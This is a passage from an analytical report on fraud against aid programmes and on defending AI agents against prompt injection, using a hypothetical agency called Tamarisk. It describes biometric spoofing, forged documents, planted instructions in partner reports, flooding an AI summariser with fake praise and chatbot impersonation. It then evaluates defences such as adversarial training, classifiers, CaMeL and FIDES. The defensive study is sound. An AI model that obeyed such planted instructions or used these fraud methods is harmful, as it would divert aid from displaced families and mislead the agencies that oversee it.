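People in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one, according to Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020). That is a fall of 1.7 percentage points in a country where about 11% of households reported having such a television. An earlier working paper version, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), put the fall at 16%. Fewer purchases do not explain the change in answers, because television sales would have had to drop by 61% to account for it, and they did not drop.

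None of the other three questions had a detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later. Even the initial television effect was not entirely robust, because it fails the stricter statistical test for examining several outcomes at once unless the analysis adjusts for earlier differences between districts.

The study did not measure whether misreporting made targeting less accurate. The government never used the added questions in its formula, so no family gained or lost aid because of them. The survey in which people under-reported their televisions did not decide benefits either. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that if the formula had counted televisions, many owners could have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying they had one. Denying one of the other items would have added 3.5 to 7 points, and a toilet is much harder to hide from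 an interviewer who walks through the house.

Estimating how many poor families would lose their places also requires knowing how many people give false answers in the census itself, which the study did not observe. Some newer eligibility scores use records of mobile-phone use instead of interviews, but people can game those too, as Björkegren and colleagues found in an experiment in Kenya.

### Getting past identity checks

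Someone who wants to collect another person's cash can try to fool the sensor with a copy of the body part it measures, such as an artificial fingerprint or, for a face check, a mask or a video. This is called spoofing. Many systems therefore include liveness detection, software that looks for signs of a living person in front of the sensor. An attacker who controls the phone or tablet may be able to bypass the camera and send a prepared video straight to the matching software.

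The evidence for these attacks comes from outside the aid sector: the DeepMasterPrints laboratory demonstration and two real incidents, the German activists' passport and the video selfies that reportedly fooled Meta's check. Aid agencies use similar technology, so the same methods could work against them. But a mask or an artificial finger is harder to use at a pay point, where staff are watching, than a fake video is to send from home.

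A dishonest employee can steal aid without fooling the fingerprint sensor. Manual work wears down fingerprints, so an agency that relies on them has to let staff pay some people another way. If Tamarisk's cashiers can record a print as unreadable and pay anyway, one of them can collect cash in the names of families who have moved away. An official could also wait outside and demand half of each family's money, and the system would still record a successful payment because the fingerprint was genuine.

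Registering twice is a different attack, and it becomes easier as the register grows. Suppose Tamarisk's software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. An impostor at the pay point who relies on luck almost always fails, but deduplication compares each new applicant with all 10,000 records. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

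1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Nearly one in ten honest newcomers would therefore appear to have registered already, and with a million records almost all of them would. Large agencies have to require a much closer match, so the software misses more of the people who have registered twice. A person who deliberately gives a poor fingerprint the second time is even more likely to go undetected.

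### Forged documents and synthetic images

At Tamarisk, a forged birth certificate for a third small child would raise the firewood seller's family from 5 points to 7 and qualify it for cash. According to unconfirmed stories, some Colombian families also claimed an extra child, but did so by borrowing a neighbour's child rather than forging documents.

A forged birth certificate works because neither a clerk nor a language model can tell from the page whether the birth took place. The model can extract the name and date correctly and still pass on false information. The certificate can only be verified by checking it against the records of the registry named on it, and many displaced people come from places where the registry has burned down or is run by the government they fled. An agency that rejects every document it can't confirm will therefore also turn away honest people.

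Generative AI makes forgeries easier to produce. An agency can catch a crude fraud when a partner submits the same photograph of a damaged house for twenty families, or the same signature on twenty receipts, but an image generator can produce a different house for each family. At Tamarisk, a family could submit such images with a claim for storm damage, or a partner could include them in a report as photographs of a distribution that never happened. The risk of synthetic evidence in aid claims is inferred from other sectors, and the closest incident described so far is the one involving Meta's video selfies. Altered delivery records are an older problem, and the agency's staff should not treat a convincing photograph as proof that food arrived.

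### Payment lists and the stolen food in Ethiopia

Once a household is on the payment list, later checks mostly test whether the right person collects the money. An employee who can edit the list may invent households, leave dead people on it, or change an account number. A shopkeeper who hands out cash for the agency can record payments to families who never came. Software that flags unusual payments may miss both kinds of fraud if they began before the agency trained it, because it will have learned to treat them as normal.

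The largest thefts tend to involve people with authority over the supply. According to Reuters' *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted*, aid workers and American officials believe the diversion of food aid in Ethiopia was one of the biggest ever documented. The American aid agency USAID paused food assistance in the northern region of Tigray on 3 May 2023 after discovering the theft (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2025). WFP paused general food distribution throughout the country on 9 June after USAID warned it of further diversion in the Gambella region. The suspensions disrupted supplies to millions of people for at least five months.

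A Tigrayan official said more than 7,000 tons of wheat were stolen in that region, enough to feed over 450,000 people for a month. The total stolen nationwide may never be known. USAID committed more than $3.3 billion in humanitarian aid to Ethiopia in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, but that is not an estimate of the loss.

Responsibility is still disputed. Tigray's authorities blamed federal and regional authorities, among others, in preliminary findings reported by PBS. According to a memo quoted by Addis Standard, federal and regional government bodies appeared to have organised the scheme, military units benefited from it and private grain traders played a part. Ethiopia's government called the suggestion that it was mainly responsible "propaganda". WFP later investigated three regions and, according to a WFP audit, found no evidence of a large scheme by its employees or partner organisations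 to divert food before distribution.

The thieves probably had no digital identity check to defeat. WFP received only the total number of recipients in each district and delivered the food to local authorities, so it had little idea who ate it. An internal audit that July (WFP, 2023) reported an absence of controls in assessments, targeting and identity verification, as well as limited monitoring and weaknesses in how staff escalated reports of diversion. Reuters found that WFP had known about thefts in Ethiopia for several years and repeatedly failed to act, which better detection software would not have fixed.

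DevelopmentAid's *Widespread food diversion impacts WFP food distributions across Ethiopia* says that, as part of the remedy, WFP promised to use technology to select the neediest people and verify their identity in real time. WFP also planned to track food from its warehouses to the families. Identity checks make it harder to claim rations for invented people, and tracking can reveal when a lorry never arrives, but neither stops soldiers from taking food from a family on its way home.

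### Complaints and reports to donors

Families who receive less than they should can complain, so anyone stealing from them has a reason to interfere. An official can threaten complainants or offer to submit their complaints for them. When AI summarises the feedback, a less conspicuous method is to send enough praise to outweigh the complaints. Suppose Tamarisk asked a language model to summarise 310 messages about last month's payments. If ten families reported that the shopkeeper kept part of their cash and his associates sent 300 messages praising the service, the model might describe recipients as satisfied without making an obvious mistake.

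If software suspends any household that several people accuse of fraud, a broker could also extort families by threatening to have his associates accuse them. An accused family would lose its cash aid at once and might wait months for someone to review the case. Both attacks are possibilities inferred from how such a system would work.

False figures spread further through reports to donors. A partner that reached 1,500 families but claims 2,000 has an excuse to keep the aid meant for the other 500, and a model that drafts Tamarisk's annual report will repeat the higher number. The donor may then use that number to set next year's budget, and the agency may use the same partner's records to train its next model for scoring eligibility.

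### False guidance and fake agencies

A criminal can also imitate the agency without touching its systems. He needs a messaging account with Tamarisk's name and logo, and a language model that answers questions in the local language. The model can hold thousands of conversations at once, each ending with a request for a registration number or a small "processing fee". Details stolen from the real agency would make the imitation more convincing, because the messages could greet people by name. The risk to aid recipients is inferred from fraud against bank customers, in which criminals imitate a trusted organisation at low cost.

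An attacker who manipulates an agency's real chatbot gains the agency's authority, which an impostor would have to fake. Even if the false answer appears only in his conversation, he can post a screenshot of it in a community group. People who see it have good reason to believe it, since it came from Tamarisk's chatbot. Correcting the chatbot afterwards does not remove the screenshots already shared.

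A false location may send a family across a front line or through a checkpoint where soldiers are looking for men of fighting age. A false date can make people miss the only payment of the month, or bring hundreds of them to a distribution site on a day when it has no guards, water or staff. Whoever posted the date will also know when they are coming.

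## First view: make the model resist manipulation

Many model developers think the language model is the best place to stop attacks like the bribed clerk's hidden passage in Tamarisk's monthly report. A better model might ignore that passage, though it would not have prevented the food theft in Ethiopia or the manipulation of Colombia's poverty scores. These developers think training and filtering can make manipulation rare enough for organisations to trust assistants and agents with real work. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes the goal as agents that can handle valuable tasks without significant risk from prompt injection, but acknowledges that this is "far from a solved problem".

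Supporters of this view argue that Tamarisk's assistant has to act on some of the requests in partners' reports, so something must distinguish genuine requests from planted ones. The model can detect clues that a fixed rule would miss, such as a partner reporting on a village it does not serve. Better training also reaches every customer who uses the model, including aid agencies with no security staff.

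This view does not require a model that resists every attack. If attackers make *N* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss is *NpL*. Cutting *p* from 30% to 0.3% makes the expected loss a hundred times smaller, as long as attackers don't respond by trying more often. Trying more often is harder for a clerk who files one report a month than for a stranger who can message a public chatbot all night.

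### Training the model

Developers teach models an order of authority, often called an instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules come first, then the operator's standing instructions, then the user's request. Text in a document or tool output has no authority of its own, so the model should treat it as information.

To teach this order, developers write or generate conversations in which the levels conflict. For example, the operator might limit the assistant to a partner's own villages, while text planted in a document calls for deletions elsewhere. The model produces several responses, and a grader, often another model, rewards those that complete the task without obeying the planted text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more likely. The examples must also include legitimate requests, or the model would learn to ignore partners altogether.

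If *x* is a planted instruction and *a* is any action the assistant might take, the aim is

P(*a* | *s*, *u*, *d* + *x*) ≈ P(*a* | *s*, *u*, *d*)

where *s*, *u* and *d* are again the operator's instructions, the user's request and the document. In other words, the planted text should barely change what the assistant does. But the model has only learned a tendency from examples, and it may fail on wording unlike any of them.

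Adversarial training searches for that wording before criminals find it. One model writes injections and a second tries to complete ordinary tasks in spite of them. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defender earns one for finishing the task without obeying it. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new methods. Mathematically, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

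min over θ of [ max over *x* of *Loss*(θ, *x*) ]

where *Loss* is high when the defender obeys the injection or fails at its task. No one can try every possible *x*, so the defender learns to resist only the kinds of attack that its opponent manages to invent.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, rewarding it for finding prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used a scaled-up version of this approach for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September.

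Adversarial training made Gemini 2.5 more resistant to manipulation but still left it vulnerable. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on that work. One test used an adaptive attack that generates candidate injections, tries them on the model, discards the failures and refines the rest. SecurityWeek reports that the attack's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Google has since replaced both models, so the figures do not describe its Gemini 4 range.

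### Marking outside text

Spotlighting shows the model which text came from outside. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's defences. In one version, the software puts a random string before and after each document, and the operator instructs the model to treat everything in between as information. Another version replaces every space in the document with an unusual symbol to mark the text throughout. The software can also encode the document in a form that a capable model can still read.

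If Tamarisk used the symbol, the clerk's false notice would carry the same mark as his table of births, so it would be harder to pass off as a message from the agency's own office. But this only helps if the model takes the mark into account, and a weaker model may misread an encoded document. Spotlighting also doesn't distinguish the clerk's forgery from an honest report that a family has moved away, because both would carry the same symbol.

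### Filters and their false alarms

Developers also surround the model with classifiers, at any of three points:

- An input classifier looks for injected instructions before the model reads a document. The Microsoft classifier that missed the EchoLeak email was of this kind.
- A tool-call classifier examines each command before the software runs it. It could compare the deletion of forty households with the employee's request to process one partner's report, and stop the command if the two did not fit.
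- An output classifier checks the answer before anyone receives it, for example for a web address with confidential details in it.

Google combines model training, classifiers for malicious instructions and safeguards elsewhere in the system, so that an attack that gets past one may fail at another. Anthropic measured the effect of surrounding safeguards by testing Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. It found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards therefore cut the success rate by about four-fifths.

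The price of a filter depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a large organisation's assistant reads 100,000 documents a day, 10 of them malicious. A filter detects 99% of malicious documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, the alarms take up more than 33 working hours a day, and the staff who review them will soon expect every alarm to be false. If the filter blocks documents automatically, it holds up 1,000 honest letters, invoices or claims a day. To make half of the alarms genuine, its developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The real share of genuine alarms may be even lower, because this example assumes that malicious documents are about twelve times as common as injections of any kind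 were on public pages in the largest web scan.

Developers can reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the new safeguards just as robust. Those filters detect requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology, so the result does not carry over directly to injection filters, but it suggests that a high rate of false alarms need not be permanent.

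In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. But his proof concerns statements about how long a program must be to produce a given prompt, and it does not directly show that an attack would get through. A filter that rejected every document would stop every attack, though it would be useless. His conclusion is plausible for useful filters because people can phrase a request in endless ways. It does not undermine the developers' view, which only requires successful attacks to be rare. Vassilev also recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules, which is close to what adversarial training does.

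### What the developers report

In OpenAI's automated test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. These figures are averages over individual attacks by GPT-Red, the kind of opponent Astra had trained against. A model may do worse against an attacker it has never trained against.

OpenAI also reports a test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in attacking AI models. The test used 1,810 injections chosen from contests in early 2026, targeting agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Astra came out months later, so the attackers had not adapted their injections to it. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

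A buyer can't assume that other models from the same company are as resistant as Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's October results. If the test had not changed since September, attacks succeeded against Sol almost 14 times as often as against Astra. An aid agency on a tight budget may well choose Sol, because in the next generation, GPT-6.2, it costs a quarter as much as Astra per unit of text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

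Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, look even better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, an agent with a true failure rate of about 2.3% of scenarios would still pass all 129 one time in twenty.

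Opus 4.8 had relied heavily on its safeguards in the browser. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without them and 0.5% with them. The higher figure is more relevant to an organisation that connects the model to its own software without building its own safeguards.

The setting can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 manipulation attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

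The scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra don't establish that Opus 5 resists injection four times as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the results that Schneier reports and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both tests came from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts, so the two companies must have used different attacks, settings or versions of the model. The ranking of models can also differ between tests. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and less often against its sister models, Terra and Luna, whereas Schneier's figures show the sister models to be less robust than Sol.

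Comparisons over time have the same problem. In the browser tests without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8. Anthropic had probably made the test harder rather than the model weaker. The number of attempts also changes the result enormously. In an older Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been

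1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

The gap suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. A single average hides this difference, and an organisation needs to know whether its own tasks are easy or hard to attack.

Both companies now sell newer models. Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Newer models aren't always more resistant to manipulation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as having observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" (jailbreaks are attempts by users to get forbidden help). In response, OpenAI made the models more cautious about high-risk requests. Independent figures may make such changes easier to spot, and Gray Swan (2026) began publishing its own in December.

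### Layers for a public chatbot

An attacker can spread a request to a public chatbot over many messages, each harmless by itself. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and tests four of the layers in a simulation. These four check each message for known signs of attack, classify its intent, track how the conversation develops and look for unusual behaviour.

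Across 1,436 scenarios, the four layers detected 72.9% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 13.8% of the harmless messages. The system could flag a doubtful message instead of blocking it, which reduced the effective false-alarm rate to 2.9%. It caught every simulated attack that escalated gradually over a conversation. It did worse on tests Patil had not written. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, it detected 47.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 70.0% in his own version.

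Patil argues that layers multiply each other's protection. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. But his four layers together missed 27%, so either each one is weak or they tend to miss the same attacks. He did not test the other three layers, which include checks by several models and referral to a human. The simulation also involved no real members of the public.

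An aid agency might also get more false alarms than occurred in the simulation. People who have fled a war ask about weapons, smugglers and violence at checkpoints because these are part of their lives, and a filter could mistake such questions for dangerous requests. At 1,000 honest questions a day, Patil's rates would mean 138 false alarms if the system blocked every suspicious message, or 29 with flagging. Flagging would offer little protection unless someone read the flagged messages.

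### What Tamarisk would do

On this view, Tamarisk would let its assistant go on editing the payment list and focus on making it hard to fool. It would choose a model with good results on tasks like its own, which involve reading documents and changing records, and give less weight to results on coding or web browsing. It would turn on the supplier's safeguards, mark partner reports as outside text, and use classifiers to check both the reports and the assistant's commands. If partners sent 400 reports a month and the report classifier had a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would have only about four false alarms a month to check. Before each change of model, the agency would test the new model on old reports with harmless injections added. Its chatbot would pass doubtful questions to a member of staff instead of refusing them.

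Suppose the assistant then obeyed 0.2% of planted passages and the clerk tried once a month. His chance of at least one success in a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^12 ≈ 2.4%

Supporters of this view could reasonably accept that risk, since the clerk might be more likely to succeed by bribing someone at Tamarisk. But the 0.2% figure comes from someone else's test, and Tamarisk's reports may be easier or harder to exploit.

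The calculation also covers only planted instructions. A model that resisted all of them would still act on a made-up report of a death, and better training might not have protected Meta's users either.

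## Second view: assume the model can be fooled and limit what it can do

Even if Tamarisk bought the most resistant model available, the clerk's hidden passage might still work one month. Supporters of the second view therefore assume that an attacker can get the model to write any command, and they build the surrounding software so that the harmful commands have no effect. In the expected loss *NpL*, training and filters reduce *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. These supporters set *p* to 1 and try to make *L*, the loss from each success, small enough to bear.

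David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He advises them to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Tamarisk, for example, would have to ask what a bribed clerk could do with a login to the payment list. He adds that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

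### The confused deputy and the privilege-drop rule

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges. The problem predates language models, and *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) credits Hardy with first describing it in 1988. Ordinary permission checks miss it because they verify only which account sent the command, and at Tamarisk that is always the assistant's account.

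*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may. If *R* is the set of permitted pairings of user and resource, the clerk's case looks much the same:

(clerk, neighbouring village's records) ∉ *R*, but (assistant, neighbouring village's records) ∈ *R*

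The software checks the second pairing when it should check the first. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

David C recommends a simple remedy that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If *P* stands for the set of actions each party may take, and the model is reading text by *n* authors, the rule leaves it with

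allowed actions = *P*(assistant) ∩ *P*(author 1) ∩ … ∩ *P*(author *n*)

where ∩ means the actions that all the sets have in common. A Tamarisk partner may report changes only in the villages it serves, so the assistant could change only those villages' records while reading its report. The hidden passage about a neighbouring village would then have no effect, however persuasive the model found it. If the assistant read two partners' reports together, it could change nothing, because the partners serve different villages. Tamarisk would have to process each report separately.

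The same rule would have stopped the Instagram thefts. The attackers had no right to change other people's email addresses, so Meta's chatbot would not have been able to do it for them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can apply a cruder version of this idea without tracking who wrote each sentence. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in one session:

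- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's second and third properties are broader than those in Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, so they also cover an agent that deletes records without sending anything out.

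Tamarisk's assistant has all three properties, and removing any one of them is possible. The agency could give the assistant only reports from its own staff, but the assistant exists to read partners' reports. It could run the assistant on a copy of the list with no real households, which would be useful only for testing. Or it could have the assistant draft changes for an employee to approve.

Meta claims that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, provided that developers sort inputs and systems correctly, which can be a matter of judgement. Suppose Tamarisk had an agent that read messages in a community group and updated a public page of payment dates. The agent would hold no private data, and the agency might not consider the page sensitive, so the agent would seem to have only two of the properties. But an injected message could still make it change a date,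 bringing hundreds of people to a site with no staff.

The rule also protects only those who follow it. Seven months after Meta published it, the company's own support chatbot took messages from strangers, had access to accounts and could change them.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) offer more detailed designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to approach this, each of which leaves the attacker some influence.

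| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Prompt it to pick an unsuitable action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Alter what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
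| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which may call other models to read text | Alter the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the removal |

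Map-reduce would suit an accounts department that wants an agent to find this month's invoices among thousands of files and forward them. If one agent read all the files, instructions planted in one of them could make it send confidential documents to a stranger. If a separate model read each file and answered only whether it was an invoice, an attacker could at most get the malicious file forwarded. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the attacker could do the same by submitting an actual invoice.

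Tamarisk's chatbot could be an action selector. It would match each question to one of fifty answers written by staff and show that answer word for word. An applicant might get the wrong answer, but nobody could make the chatbot say anything staff had not written. It would also be useless for questions staff had not foreseen.

### CaMeL and a planted request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check before every action. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed separating the model that plans from the model that reads. According to TechSpot, CaMeL's main parts are a planning model with tools, a quarantined model without tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and traces where each piece of data came from.

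Suppose the clerk changes his method and hides a request in his September report to add twelve names to Tamarisk's payment list. An employee asks the assistant to update the list from the report. With CaMeL, the planning model would see her request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the report. It would write a program like this simplified one:

```
report  = read_report(partner=7, month="September")
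changes = quarantined_model("List births, deaths and moves", report)
for c in changes:
    update_household(c.number, c.event, c.date)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and labels the report as partner 7's work. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the report, including the hidden passage, and returns a list in a fixed format: an existing household number, one of three events and a date. The interpreter gives the list the same label as the report. Before each update on the last line, the interpreter checks the labels against Tamarisk's policy, which might allow partner 7 to report changes only in its own villages. If an update breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee to confirm it.

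The clerk's request fails because the program has no command for adding a household. The planning model chose the commands before any software opened the report, and it never reads the clerk's words. Those words may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and its form has no space for a new name.

In another month, the employee might also ask the assistant to register newcomers, so the program would include a command to add households. The program could then pass the twelve names to that command, and the policy would have to prevent their addition. If Tamarisk required every new household to have a registration record made by its own staff, the interpreter would find only partner 7's label on the names and block the additions.

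The clerk could still get the quarantined model to report a false death in one of his own villages, but he could do the same by typing the death into the visible table. If the labels and policy are right, prompt injection gives him no power he didn't already have as the author of the report.

This protection depends on the planning model choosing the actions itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to the paper, the guarantee fails if the quarantined model gains control over part of the plan. The study restricted how its agents could call the quarantined model and added redundant checks inside that model, but did not give the agents CaMeL-style policies.

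### What CaMeL's tests found

AgentDojo, the standard test for these defences, contains 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so each task would cost almost three times as much at the same price per token.

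An independent test on newer models found a much larger loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. The attack results below combine both models and cover only the runs that finished.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
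|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% and 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

The checks stopped every attack but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. With only 16 different tasks, these percentages are uncertain by more than 20 points either way. The banking tasks also depend more than usual on instructions found in files, which probably explains much of the difference from CaMeL's published 77%.

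Even without policy checks, more than 99% of the attacks failed. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a command that a sensible plan for that task would never include. An injected instruction to make a payment can't succeed when the user wanted only a summary of recent transactions. But a real attacker can choose a time when the task does call for the command he needs. Tamarisk's clerk, for example, would plant his names in a month when the assistant was registering newcomers.

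Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave the file's author control. A Tamarisk employee who told the assistant to "do whatever the report asks" would take the same risk, and only the policy checks could stop the clerk.

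Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking of confidential data. If a program changes a value because of a secret, CaMeL marks the value as secret. It doesn't mark the value if the program leaves it unchanged because of the secret, although an observer can learn just as much from that. Another leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failed attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

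To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on software whose security properties they proved mathematically, with a computer checking the proofs. Before reading any outside text, Randori's planning model can also declare that it will trust a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, so a strict design need not lose as much usefulness as CaMeL did. Both successful attacks relied on a careless declaration of trust, which the proofs do not cover.

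### Microsoft's labels

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, uses labels to control where information can go. A label can record who may have written a piece of data and who may read it. When the agent combines data *x* and *y*, the software works out the new label:

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

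readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Anyone who could have influenced either piece of data could have influenced the result (∪ means everyone in either set), but only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result. At Tamarisk, if a reply drew on both a partner's report and the confidential phone list, the partner would count as a possible writer of the reply but not as a permitted reader. One FIDES policy blocks important actions based on untrusted data. A second stops the agent from sending data to anyone not permitted to read it, so the clerk would not receive the phone numbers even if he had asked for them in his hidden passage.

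CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, whereas the FIDES planner can decide its next step after seeing some results. FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the results themselves. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, the model might be allowed to answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, which gives an attacker very little room to insert instructions.

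Costa and colleagues prove that secret data cannot flow directly to a place the policy forbids, but they do not claim to stop every inference. If Tamarisk's assistant emailed a partner only about households with a medical exemption, the partner could infer that any household it received an email about had one. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's request, the agent's settings and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It therefore would not cover a malicious tool description like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated.

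With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three against the full system. Without any attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES with its checks completed 52.5%. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent reduced its score to 37.5%, so hiding untrusted text from the planner recovered some of the loss. A better model recovered more in some settings, such as the travel tasks, where FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. Both models are now old, and FIDES might reduce a current model's score less.

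### A false household count

None of these systems can tell whether a partner's report is true. Suppose Tamarisk shares out a $50,000 winter fund among villages according to how many households each one has. The clerk's village has 400 of the district's 2,000 households, so it should get $10,000. He reports 600, which raises the district's total to 2,200 and his village's share to

$50,000 × 600/2,200 ≈ $13,600

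The planning model writes a correct program to divide the fund. The quarantined model copies the number accurately, the interpreter labels it as coming from the partner, and the policy lets partners report their own household numbers. The other villages lose about $3,600 even though every safeguard works as intended.

Isolation protects the agent's actions from unauthorised instructions, but it does not check the facts those actions are based on. In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user had asked the agent to make the payment requested in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues found that the developers of four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, had encountered the same problem and treated it as beyond what their defences could stop.

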